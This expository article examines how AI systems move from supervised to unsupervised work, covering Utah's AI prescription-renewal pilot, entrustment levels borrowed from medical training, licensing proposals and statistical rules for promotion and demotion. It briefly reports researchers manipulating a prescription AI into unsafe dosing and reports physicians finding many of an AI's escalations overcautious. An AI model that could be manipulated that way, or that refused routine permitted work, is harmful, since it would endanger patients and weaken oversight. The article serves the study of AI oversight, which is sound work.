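# Moving an AI from supervised to unsupervised work after validation

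## What it means to take an AI out of supervision

Some AI systems start work with a person approving each decision and later act alone, once somebody has judged their record good enough. Such schemes exist in medicine, driving and software engineering. The details differ, but the schemes all resemble the training of doctors. The AI does the real task while people watch, and the people in charge use the resulting record to decide how much supervision to keep.

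In **supervised operation**, the AI does the task, but a person must either approve its output before it takes effect or watch and be able to stop it in time. In **unsupervised operation**, the output takes effect without prior approval, though people may still check some of it afterwards. **Graduation** is the decision to move an AI from supervised to unsupervised operation for a stated task. **Demotion** is the AI's return to closer supervision. **Validation** means gathering and judging evidence on whether an AI is good enough for a stated task under stated conditions.

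### One prescription, four stages

A woman in Utah who has taken lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for years can ask an AI to renew her prescription when it runs out. The AI works under an agreement between the health technology company Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), a state body that can temporarily relax rules. She proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI checks that the name on the label matches hers and looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network for electronic prescription records. It then asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, and whether her health has changed. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it refers her to a physician. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

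Renewing a prescription is often clerical work, but the Utah Medical Board (2026), in a letter objecting to the scheme, argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects, contraindications and interactions. It also argued that patients who continue without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Suppose the woman has begun taking ibuprofen every day for a bad knee. Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and strain the kidneys. She bought it without a prescription and does not think to mention it, so the AI does not find out and approves the renewal. Who can stop the error, and when, depends on the stage.

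In **shadow mode**, the AI runs on her case, but its output is only recorded. A doctor handles the request as usual, perhaps asks about painkillers, and holds back the renewal. The AI's mistake affects nobody, and a later comparison shows that the AI and the doctor disagreed. The comparison cannot show what would have happened to her if somebody had acted on the AI's answer. Doctronic's three phases in Utah do not include a shadow stage. The company's proposal instead cited a comparison of its AI with clinicians over 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters, in which the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. This is only indirect evidence about renewals, because diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from renewing an old prescription.

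**Prior review** means that a person checks the AI's decision before it takes effect. In Utah, a licensed physician was to read each renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. The physician can stop an error at this stage, but only if it is visible. If the AI's history omits the patient's ibuprofen, a reviewer working from that history would have to ask the patient again to find out about it. Reviewers may also show **automation bias**, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision may add only "a veneer of human oversight" to a process that is in effect automatic.

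For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy, and physicians read every case later. The AI has already graduated at this stage, called **retrospective review**, even though a doctor still looks at everything. Only two people can now stop the error before the woman takes a tablet. The pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI, may refer it to a Doctronic physician, and the woman herself may ask for a human review at any point. The reviewing physician can still call her and stop the treatment, but by then she may have been taking both drugs for days.

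The next stage is **sampled review**, in which physicians check a fraction of the decisions. Under the Utah agreement, they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month. If the sample is random, there is a 90 to 95% chance that no physician ever reads the patient's case. If one does, she may have nearly finished a 30-day supply by then. Sampling therefore does little for her, but it shows whether errors are becoming more common, which protects later patients.

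Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight, which includes policy, governance and review after the fact, and mostly detects and corrects failures. They call the two together "supervision", which is broader than supervised operation as defined above because it includes the retrospective and sampled stages. Their main point about review after the fact is that it helps only if the reviewer can detect the error and somebody can reverse it or at least limit the harm. A bank that discovers a fraudulent transfer in time can reverse it. A doctor can't take back a tablet the patient has swallowed but can prevent the next wrong dose, which for most blood pressure drugs is much better than nothing. If a drug does its damage with the first wrong dose, reviewing every case a week later would be close to useless.

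### Scope, escalation and mutual supervision

An AI graduates only within a **scope**, which is the set of tasks, cases and conditions for which it may act alone. This scope matters as much as the stage the AI has reached. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that an agreement covers one named company, one product and one set of tasks for a limited time. Each prescribing pilot has a fixed list of roughly 20 to 200 medicines, none of them controlled substances. Doctronic's whole list was originally going to advance together, but the office now requires each group of medicines to build up its own record of 250 prescriptions before it can advance. The same AI could therefore be unsupervised for one group of medicines while still supervised for another.

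**Escalation** means that the AI hands an individual case to a person instead of deciding it. In the Utah pilots, the triggers include signs that a condition is worsening, a mismatch in the patient's identity or records, and any safety concern. During the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, the AI escalated 28% of requests, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, and physicians thought 31% of those escalations overcautious. Some excess caution is acceptable at the start. It is more worrying if a company trims escalations to save on doctors' time, and the Utah office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. However, no contract can make the AI escalate a problem that nothing in the case reveals, such as ibuprofen the patient hasn't mentioned.

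In **mutual supervision**, people check the AI's work and the AI also checks theirs. The renewal process already gives the AI an opportunity to do this, because it reviews everything the patient takes and may find two drugs that her own doctors should not have combined. If it sends that finding to a physician who has to respond, it is checking a doctor's earlier decision as well as submitting its own for approval. This arrangement needs a rule for disagreements, because a warning that the doctor may silently dismiss is a much weaker check than one that delays the prescription.

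### Capability and permission

Taking an AI out of supervision changes what people allow it to do, but it need not change the software. Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil build a framework on this distinction in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). They start from the observation that an employee may be able to do a job alone and still need a signature first. They rate an AI system separately for its capability (C1 to C5) and for the autonomy the organisation allows it (A1 to A5).

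| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Permission (A): what it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or return a result when called | Run a single bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Advise, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete a task that a person has defined | Act under supervision, with approval, reversibility or some other safeguard against harm |
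| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving single steps |
| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt an entire operation | Act under policies that people set in advance, without routine intervention |

The capability assessment comes first and limits the level a system can receive, so a C3 system can receive A3 at most. Reviewers then consider what a failure could do, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable for it, and choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system needs to be redesigned before anyone uses it.

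Two systems in use at the company show how the two ratings can differ. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. It can diagnose and repair a problem on its own, which makes it C4, but the company holds it at A3 because a badly judged repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, for which staff have about 20,000 field reports a year to review. It rates C3 but may only advise, at A2, because its answers are hard to verify independently and a wrong choice of equipment cannot be undone once the equipment is down the well.

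The separation also makes demotion easier. Zheng and colleagues note that the company could move the data system from A3 back to A2 if operating conditions changed, without reassessing its capability. Nobody would have to prove that the system had become worse. This matters because the first sign of trouble is often a change in the surroundings, such as new kinds of patient or a missing safeguard, rather than a measurable decline in the AI.

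On this scale, the Utah renewal could be at A3 with or without supervision. An AI that waits for a physician's approval belongs at A3. But A3 also includes an AI that acts without approval if its actions are reversible or a safeguard limits the harm, and one could argue that the pharmacist is such a safeguard. Two organisations could therefore report the same level while only one has a person approving each decision.

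The framework also gives little detail on what should earn a system more freedom. It expects an organisation to build confidence and get better at undoing mistakes, and it leaves the judgement of acceptable risk to the company's existing questionnaires. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, address the question more directly. They describe four stages, from agents that only assist to agents that act within audited policies, and want each step to depend on demonstrated reliability rather than assumed readiness. However, they do not say how much reliability is enough, and their worked example, an agent that answers customers' emails, illustrates their approach without testing it.

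### Four questions about any graduation

A list of stages, then, reveals rather little about how careful a scheme is. Four questions reveal more.

1. What evidence did the scheme require?
2. Who produced that evidence?
3. Who decided that it was enough?
4. What would reverse the decision?

The usual evidence is the **agreement rate**, the share of the AI's decisions that the reviewing person would also have made or accepted. In a newer Utah pilot, the company Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne creams. It must reach 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians and miss no case that called for an immediate stop, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The second condition matters because an average can hide a rare and serious mistake. Agreement also can't reveal mistakes that the AI and the physician share. In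 the ibuprofen case, if both overlook the drug, the renewal counts as a success.

The second question is partly about incentives. Doctronic reports its own results to the state each month, and its chief executive was an author of the 500-encounter comparison. The figures may still be right, and the Utah office says it verifies the key ones, but a company that hopes to graduate to unsupervised work has reasons to interpret doubtful cases in its own favor. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the prescription reviews in the acne pilot, an arrangement that makes the evidence somewhat more independent of the company.

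Doctronic needs the state office's approval to move from prior review to retrospective review. At ExxonMobil, the organisation that benefits from the system also sets its level of permission. This is ordinary for an internal data tool but would be harder to defend where the public bears the risk.

Schemes tend to describe how an AI gains independence in more detail than how it loses it. In Utah, an AI that misses a benchmark stays at its current level of supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can also require changes if it sees new risks, according to its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Either side may end the agreement at any time for any reason, after which the ordinary licensing rules apply again. But ending a service is more drastic than returning the AI to closer supervision, and a regulator may hesitate to do it when patients have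 come to rely on the service. A scheme that specifies in advance what would send the AI back to prior review depends less on whether the person in charge is willing to act.

### Two ways of gathering the evidence

Utah's reviews are a form of **live validation**, which means validation on real cases whose outcomes affect people, usually under supervision. Utah's cases come from patients who need their medicine. While the service runs, evidence accumulates and the state can give the AI more or less freedom. The office says that gathering this evidence is its main reason for making these agreements.

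A **separate trial** is a study set up apart from ordinary service, with its own protocol and endpoints (the outcomes it measures), and finished before the AI goes into use. For renewals, researchers would fix in advance which patients could take part, how many they needed and what would count as success. They might randomly assign half the patients to the AI and half to a doctor, then compare blood pressure and hospital admissions six months later. Nobody would decide whether to offer the AI to the public until the trial had ended and the researchers had reported the results.

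Both methods can involve real patients and keep a doctor available. A separate trial produces evidence before the decision to deploy, whereas live validation gets its evidence from a limited deployment. The two methods also tend to compare different things. A trial of the kind just described compares the health of two groups of patients, while a reviewing physician in Utah compares the AI's decision with their own opinion of the same case. A live scheme can also follow patients' health, and the Utah agreement requires Doctronic to report any adverse outcome of a renewal that it learns about.

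## Treating an AI like a doctor in training

Teaching hospitals have used live validation to train new doctors for generations. A new doctor treats real patients while a senior doctor watches, and what the senior doctor sees affects how closely the new doctor is supervised the following month. Several proposals for medical AI copy this arrangement closely. The AI would take examinations, complete a residency (for people, the years of supervised clinical work after medical school) and receive a licence that a board could revoke.

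### How hospitals come to trust a trainee

A hospital gives a trainee independence one unit of work at a time, rather than all at once. These units are called **entrustable professional activities** (EPAs), a term the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005. Taking a patient's history is one EPA, and handing patients over to the next shift is another. A resident may do the first alone and still need supervision for the second. *Graded autonomy and grounded self-determination in health professions education* (Chen, Ladenheim and colleagues, 2024) describes trainees who start at the edge of a clinical community and take on its work "step by step and EPA by EPA".

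For each activity, supervisors choose among five levels of supervision. The right-hand column gives the nearest arrangement for an AI.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Nearest arrangement for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe without acting | Shadow mode |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | Prior review, or a person who watches and can stop the AI |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor close by, who comes when called and checks afterwards | Retrospective review of every case, with escalation |
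| 4 | Act alone, with only distant oversight | Sampled review |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | The AI checks other people's work |

For an AI, the move from supervised to unsupervised work falls between levels 2 and 3, although medicine reserves the word "unsupervised" for level 4. A resident at level 3 may treat a patient at night while the supervisor sleeps down the corridor. The patient's safety then depends on the resident's judgement about when to wake the supervisor, so supervisors care a great deal about whether a trainee will admit that a case is beyond their ability.

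Supervisors make many of these decisions on the spot, such as whether a resident can put in a chest drain tonight. They consider the risk of the procedure, how ill the patient is, how busy the ward is and how well they know the resident. A lasting decision, such as a move to level 4, usually goes to a committee that draws on direct observation, chart reviews and reports from colleagues. A supervisor may also ask what the resident would have done in a finished case if a detail had been different, for example if the patient had been pregnant. The answer gives some idea of how the resident would treat patients nobody has yet watched them treat.

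Chen and colleagues call entrustment "a forward-facing decision" because the supervisor has to use a record of past patients to predict what will happen to future ones. They also warn that too much supervision does harm, as too little does, because it holds back trainees' learning. That concern doesn't obviously apply to AI, since a model in clinical use doesn't usually learn from the cases it handles unless its developer retrains it. Working with less supervision won't in itself improve the model, so loosening supervision needs some other justification, such as saving doctors' time or helping patients who can't get an appointment.

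### Ability, integrity and benevolence

Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, apply entrustment directly to AI. They write about AI used in medical education, such as software that screens medical school applications or appraises the quality of teachers' feedback, not AI that treats patients. They propose that educators consider one task at a time and judge the tool's ability (competence to do the task accurately), integrity (transparency and honesty), and benevolence (alignment with ethical principles).

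All three apply to patient care too. In the case of the Utah patient who wants more lisinopril, the agreement rate is a rough measure of the AI's ability. Its integrity would matter if it failed to find her pharmacy record, because it could report the gap or write a history that seems complete. Its benevolence would be in doubt if it nudged her towards a drug that earned the company more money.

Integrity and benevolence are harder to judge in software than in a resident. After three months of working nights with a resident, a supervisor has seen them admit small mistakes and can reasonably expect the same honesty about large ones. It is much less clear that a language model that admits a record is missing will be candid about anything else. The AI's benevolence also depends heavily on the company that writes its instructions and decides how the service makes money. The Cicero Institute's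 *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would regulate the business itself by imposing a duty of loyalty, forbidding algorithms that steer patients for financial benefit and keeping commercial content out of the interface. Inspectors could check for most of this without judging the AI's character.

### A licence for software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical AI as a medical device. It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks, according to *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025). Generative models don't fit this system well, because a single model can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and answer a patient's questions. Responsibility is also harder to trace. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that one company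 may build the underlying model, another may adapt it and a third may supply plug-ins.

Bressman and colleagues therefore propose to license such systems much as states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who treat patients under varying degrees of supervision. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel took up the idea in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), which concerns AI that makes decisions about care "without per-case clinician review". Bergman explained to Penn LDI how their version would work in a rural clinic that had lost most or all of its physicians:

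1. The AI takes all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty examinations. It must score at or above the median of recent human test-takers.
2. It then works in the clinic under supervision, as a resident would. Human clinicians review its cases until it has shown adequate performance on a set number of patients.
3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that clinic. It might take histories and recommend next steps but still need a clinician to prescribe. Cases that are serious or out of scope go to a person.
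4. The licence runs for one or two years and then needs renewal, with monitoring throughout.

Utah's pilot, which prompted much of this debate, already lets an AI renew a prescription by itself. Bergman's licensed AI would in one respect have less freedom than the AI in that pilot.

Bressman and colleagues give more detail on how an AI could lose its licence. According to Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner*, the developer would first seek a core licence for the base model, and the AI would then do its residency in an accredited clinical setting. Every year, the AI would rerun updated benchmarks for each competence, and the licensing board would examine its clinical results. The board would also hear complaints, and could put the AI on probation, require a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke the licence. A public database would list the models the board had disciplined.

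Each hospital's own AI committee would separately decide which of the licensed functions to allow on site, and could withdraw one or switch the model off if local results fell below a threshold. Hospitals can already stop a surgeon from operating on their premises without affecting the surgeon's licence. This local power is probably the more useful one for demoting an AI, since a committee on site can act while a national board is still collecting documents.

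Both groups would have an outside body set the standard, but they differ somewhat on who should run the system. Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal digital licensing board, though they suggest that the FDA could assess models before release and state medical boards could handle discipline. Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department. The office would be funded by developers' fees, and its certification would bind the states.

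This is also Bressman's main complaint in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He describes a pattern in which companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are adequate, and promise to study performance after deployment. He compares this to American medicine before the 1910 Flexner Report, which exposed how unevenly medical schools trained doctors and led to common standards.

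Other supporters of licensing would move faster. The Cicero Institute's bill guarantees a final decision within 90 days of a complete application and creates a two-year provisional licence. The American Legislative Exchange Council's model bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, covers AI that may diagnose, treat and prescribe without supervision of each case. A deadline prevents a regulator from delaying a decision indefinitely. It also makes the regulator decide on whatever evidence the company has assembled by then, so the definition of a complete application matters a great deal.

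### What an examination can predict

Bergman's first step is an examination, but Bressman thinks passing this kind of test now reveals little about an AI. He argues that a model can score very well and still invent facts, tell users what they want to hear or behave erratically with real patients. If he is right, Bergman's median would exclude very few models, and evaluators would have to do nearly all the selection during the supervised period.

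Exams work for people because examiners can infer much more than they test. A young doctor who can explain why lisinopril raises potassium can almost certainly also read the date on a pill bottle, hear that a patient is too breathless to finish a sentence, and refuse a stranger who wants three times the usual dose of an opioid. Exams don't test these easier abilities because in people they come with the harder ones. An AI acquires its abilities differently and may have the hard ones without the easy ones. Even a student who had failed pharmacology would know not to triple an opioid dose or label methamphetamine as safe, but *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) recounts how researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into doing both.

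The supervised period helps because reviewers see the AI doing the actual job. But they still have to extrapolate from a few hundred mostly ordinary cases to the unusual one that comes later. For a resident, they can also use what they know about people. An AI's clean record on 250 prescription renewals helps predict how it will handle similar renewals, but is little evidence of how it will handle a patient who is trying to deceive it. This is a good reason to keep an AI's scope close to the cases reviewers have seen, and to widen it in smaller steps than a resident would need.

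One reply is that people can test an AI far more often than they can test a doctor. They can run thousands of invented patients through it overnight and do so again after every update. They can also change one fact at a time, as the supervisor does by asking about pregnancy, but many more times than a resident would tolerate. Testers could add daily ibuprofen to a thousand medication histories and count how often the AI noticed, then repeat the test with patients who mention the drug only if asked. They could include questions so easy that nobody would think to ask a doctor. A resident, by contrast, may finish training without seeing some rare emergencies.

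For a narrow task such as renewing prescriptions, this advantage may well make up for the AI's unfamiliar mix of abilities, because testers can list most of the ways a renewal can go wrong. The argument is weaker for open-ended care, because testers can test only for failures they have thought of, and an invented patient has only the problems that somebody wrote into the script.

### One doctor in a thousand clinics

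A resident with a mistaken belief about a drug endangers their own patients, and colleagues who trained elsewhere may notice. An AI with the same mistaken belief endangers patients at every clinic that uses it. Suppose 1,000 clinics each use a model for 20 prescription renewals a day, and it makes a certain dangerous error once in 10,000 renewals. The error occurs about twice a day across all the clinics, but only about once every 500 days at any one clinic, so no clinic's reviewers would recognise a pattern. If all the clinics reported to one place, somebody might recognise it within a week or two, and the developer could correct every copy at once.

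The copies also work in different settings. Bergman calls local validation "nonnegotiable" and cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool for predicting a life-threatening reaction to infection. He says it shows that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results in another hospital's patients. His licence therefore applies to a particular setting. But this requirement is hard to meet in his own example, a rural clinic that has lost its physicians, because hardly anyone is left there to review the AI's cases. Physicians elsewhere could review them remotely, though they would know less about the local patients.

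A doctor changes little in the month after passing an examination, but a developer can replace the model behind a medical service between two appointments, so an annual retest would come too late. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, which argues for conditional approval of clinical AI, recommends a formal reassessment at fixed intervals and after any material change to the system, its use, patients, vendor or setting. The reassessment could end in restriction, suspension or withdrawal. At least one named party outside the team that runs the AI, such as an ethics committee or a patient body, should be able to demand a review.

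Somebody has to decide which changes are material. A new base model certainly is and a new greeting presumably isn't, but changes to the AI's instructions, which a company may rewrite every few weeks, are harder to classify. Even a patch that a board orders as discipline produces a slightly different AI, so its good record belongs partly to the old version. Frequent testing helps, since the developer can rerun all the tests after each change and return the AI to prior review if the results shift. Unlike a doctor's supervisors, the developer can also restore an earlier version.

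An AI also bears no personal liability. A doctor who harms a patient through carelessness may be sued or lose the right to practise, and presumably takes more care as a result. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable for an AI with a restricted licence or a higher-risk function, and would make developers liable as the AI gained autonomy in lower-risk work. Legal responsibility would then pass to the developer when the AI graduated to making decisions unsupervised, which gives the developer some reason not to seek graduation too early.

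Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, are sympathetic to the proposal but consider liability unresolved. They also doubt that licensing can work without some central regulation, because somebody has to assess each model's potential for harm before deployment, and they leave open whether medical boards or similar bodies could develop the expertise. A partial reply on liability is that companies have a great deal to lose, even if their software doesn't. If a board revoked the licence of a widely used model, its developer would lose every clinic using it on the same day. Patients would lose the service too, so a board might hesitate for the same reason as a regulator in Utah. The Cicero Institute's bill would require plans for winding a service down without interrupting care, which would make the threat of revocation more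 credible.

### The American Medical Association's objection

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, rejects letting AI practise alone. In June 2026 its House of Delegates adopted policies saying that AI should assist physicians, not make decisions autonomously, and that physicians should oversee any use of it in patient care. In November the association announced in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* (2026) that an AI cannot hold a physician's licence. Its chief executive, John Whyte, had already asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in the emergency room.

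Most people probably wouldn't choose an unsupervised AI if a doctor were available. But an emergency physician who has joined an AI company argues in the Los Angeles Times that many Americans are choosing "between AI and nothing" because of cost and the shortage of doctors. Bergman similarly argues that AI that helps physicians work faster can stretch the existing workforce only so far, and that only AI that works with little or no supervision adds capacity. The argument is much stronger for a repeat prescription or a cold sore than for chest pain. It also implies that places with few doctors would get unsupervised AI first, and those places would have the most trouble finding someone to take over when it fails.

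The AMA's position is less absolute than its slogans. In October 2026 it released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* gives its central principle as "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance", and reports that oversight can change as the evidence does, which is close to ten Cate's view. According to the National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*, the association has also proposed billing rules that would let hospitals charge for an algorithm's analysis of scans, laboratory results or heart recordings even when no physician performs it.

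These positions are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes a licence from entrustment. An American physician's licence covers medicine in general, and training, custom and hospital rules keep a dermatologist out of the operating theatre. Bergman is asking for a far narrower licence, to take histories in one clinic, which is more like an EPA than a physician's licence. The AMA could refuse to call any AI a physician while hospitals entrusted particular functions to it. The remaining dispute is whether an AI may ever perform such a function without a physician in charge. The June policies rule this out, but the October framework seems not to.

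The AMA also disagrees with Bressman and colleagues, who would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable when a supervised AI causes harm. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA adopted a policy on 9 November under which liability for a defective clinical AI should rest with the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, and physicians should be free to ignore an AI's recommendation without legal risk. Physicians would keep the final say but carry less of the liability, which weakens the argument that a physician must be in charge so that someone is answerable.

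Physicians have an obvious interest in remaining necessary, but their opponents have interests too. A viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 argued that AI alone will probably provide better care in cognitive medical tasks than physicians will, whether or not they use AI. Its authors include the chief executive of the AI health company Curai Health, the investor Vinod Khosla, and Emanuel, who also co-wrote the licensing proposal, as TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports. Studies can answer whether a supervising doctor improves an AI's results. They are less able to settle the other half of Whyte's case, that patients are owed a human who understands their circumstances and answers for the decision.

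The viewpoint also predicts that the gap between AI and physicians will widen because physicians who rely on AI will lose their skills. Bressman lists this loss among the risks that hospitals should study, along with "never-skilling", in which young doctors never acquire the skills. Bergman would hand history-taking and routine cases to an AI early on, but residents learn by doing that work. If they stop doing it, a hospital that later needs to demote its AI may have nobody competent to supervise it or take the work back.

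## How many supervised cases are enough

Any scheme like Bergman's or Utah's requires someone to choose the number of supervised cases, such as Utah's 250 prescriptions, and decide what counts as adequate performance. This is partly a judgement about risk and partly arithmetic, because a given number of cases can rule out some failure rates but not others.

### A promotion rule in formulas

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes graduation to unsupervised work in a set of formulas, where most schemes use words. Weber and Taneja work at Pheo, which makes software for controlling AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). Their AI learns by watching a professional and from that person's corrections, and it gains freedom one skill at a time. It might answer routine emails alone while a person still approves every contract it drafts.

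| Tier | What the AI may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observe people at work, without producing anything | Guides what the AI infers |
| L0 | Write drafts that stay in a sandbox | Reviews every draft |
| L1 | Prepare outputs that are meant to take effect | Approves each one first |
| L2 | Carry out the skill alone | Steps in only when exceptions arise |

The AI leaves Pre-L0 when a person authorises it after a period of observation. Every later promotion also depends on its record. Weber and Taneja divide the AI's outputs into consecutive windows, W, of N outputs each. For an output x, c(x) is 1 if a person had to correct it and 0 if not. The correction rate of a window is the share of its outputs that needed correcting:

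ρ(W) = (1/|W|) · Σ c(x), summed over every x in W

Here |W| is the number of outputs in the window. Some organisations will also have a validated quality scorer, a program that gives each output a score Q(x). In that case, enough of the outputs must score well:

(1/|W|) · Σ 1[Q(x) ≥ τ] ≥ p

The term 1[Q(x) ≥ τ] equals 1 if the score reaches τ, the lowest acceptable score, and 0 otherwise. The left side is therefore the share of acceptable outputs, and p is the share required. The full rule for moving from one tier to the next is:

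Graduate(Lᵢ → Lᵢ₊₁) ⟺ (C1 ∧ C2) ∧ (¬SCORER ∨ Q1) ∧ (H_auth = 1)

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The conditions are:

- C1: ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋ₖ). The correction rate in the current window is lower than it was k windows earlier. Weber and Taneja use k = 3.
- C2: ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr. The correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
- Q1: The current window meets the quality requirement. This applies only if there is a scorer.
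- H_auth = 1: A person has explicitly authorised the promotion. The AI cannot promote itself.

Apart from k, Weber and Taneja give no values, so an organisation has to choose them. Suppose a firm whose AI drafts replies to customers at L1 chooses windows of 50 outputs, a correction limit of 4%, a lowest acceptable score of 0.8 and a required share of 90%. The reviewer corrects 9 replies in the first window, 6 in the second, 4 in the third and 2 in the fourth. The correction rate in the fourth window is 4%, which is just within the limit and below the 18% of three windows earlier. If 46 of the 50 replies in that window score at least 0.8, the share is 92%, which is also enough. The AI may then start sending replies by itself, after 200 supervised ones, as soon as a manager signs.

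The manager should probably hesitate. With 2 corrections in 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true correction rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so the true rate could be more than three times the limit. The improvement condition adds little, because an AI whose true rate stayed at 4% would meet it by chance about 40% of the time. The condition also means that an AI that never needs correcting can never move to unsupervised work, because its correction rate can't be lower than the zero it had three windows earlier.

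The AI is demoted automatically if its correction rate rises above a second limit, ρ_demote, or if a measure of how unfamiliar its inputs are exceeds a limit, u_max. To return, it has to satisfy the whole rule again and obtain a new authorisation. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a design for agents that repeat similar tasks, also requires a person to authorise each promotion but not a reduction in autonomy. This seems right, since a mistaken promotion may harm somebody, which is worse than the extra reviewing a mistaken demotion causes.

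Weber and Taneja use a rate as the trigger so that ordinary noise doesn't move the AI back and forth between tiers, but this makes the trigger slow to react. Suppose the firm demotes its AI when the correction rate in a window exceeds 10%, which means at least 6 corrections in 50 replies. If the true rate doubled from 4% to 8%, each window would have only about a 21% chance of triggering demotion, and the AI would send about 240 more replies on average before being demoted. These figures assume that somebody still checks every reply. At L2 a person steps in only for exceptions, so the correction rate may fall because fewer people are checking.

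Nobody has tested whether this rule promotes the right AIs. Weber and Taneja did run a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, in which one language model wrote answers and another scored them on six qualities. Giving the system structured material on a professional's methods raised the mean score from 0.717 to 0.957. On a new topic, the mean slipped to 0.930, but the score for actionability (whether the answer gives a clear next step) fell to 0.770. This is a good reason to track each quality separately. However, the pilot did not promote or demote any AI, the published scores came from the judging model before any person had checked the answers, and Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals.

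### What a clean record can rule out

In a later paper, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) ask what failure rate an organisation can tolerate and how many cases it needs to rule out a higher one. They criticise the common practice of letting an agent act alone after ten approvals in a row.

If an AI fails at a rate ε and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − ε)ⁿ. The upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is down to 5%:

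(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, so ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

An AI with a failure rate above 3/n would complete n supervised cases without a failure less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, gives the figures for 20 and 50 trials, and the same formula gives the figures for other numbers of trials.

| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
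|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Taneja and Weber estimate that after ten clean cases, the chance that the eleventh fails is about 8%, not 26%, if every failure rate is assumed equally likely at the start. The bound is as high as 26% because ten cases can't distinguish an AI that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails. Similarly, 250 clean cases are compatible with about 12 failures among the next 1,000 patients. The number of cases needed grows quickly for very rare events, which is why claims about fatal crashes need so many miles of driving.

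An organisation can also use the formula to calculate how many cases it needs for a failure rate it is willing to accept. Taneja and Weber suggest a tolerance of 10% for an agent that writes documentation, which requires 29 clean approvals in a row. A tolerance of 5% for ordinary computer commands requires 59, and 2% for changes to a company's business software requires 149. These tolerances are only proposals, and their own product still applies a single threshold to all such actions. For thirteen kinds of action, including deleting a code repository and reading credentials, they consider no number of approvals enough, because "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable".

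Most real records contain some failures or disagreements. Suppose that physicians accept 228 of an AI's 250 decisions, an agreement rate of 91.2%. The 95% interval runs from about 87% to 94%. If the scheme requires 90%, the observed rate passes, but the true rate may well be too low. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has a sensible rule for this situation. A claim counts as supported only if the worse end of the interval meets the threshold. It counts as refuted if the observed rate misses the threshold, and otherwise as unresolved. The AI with 228 acceptances is unresolved at 90%, so the reviewers should look at more cases. At 95%, the threshold in Utah's acne pilot, physicians would have to accept at least 244 of 250 decisions to be confident that the true rate met the threshold.

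### What a sample can find

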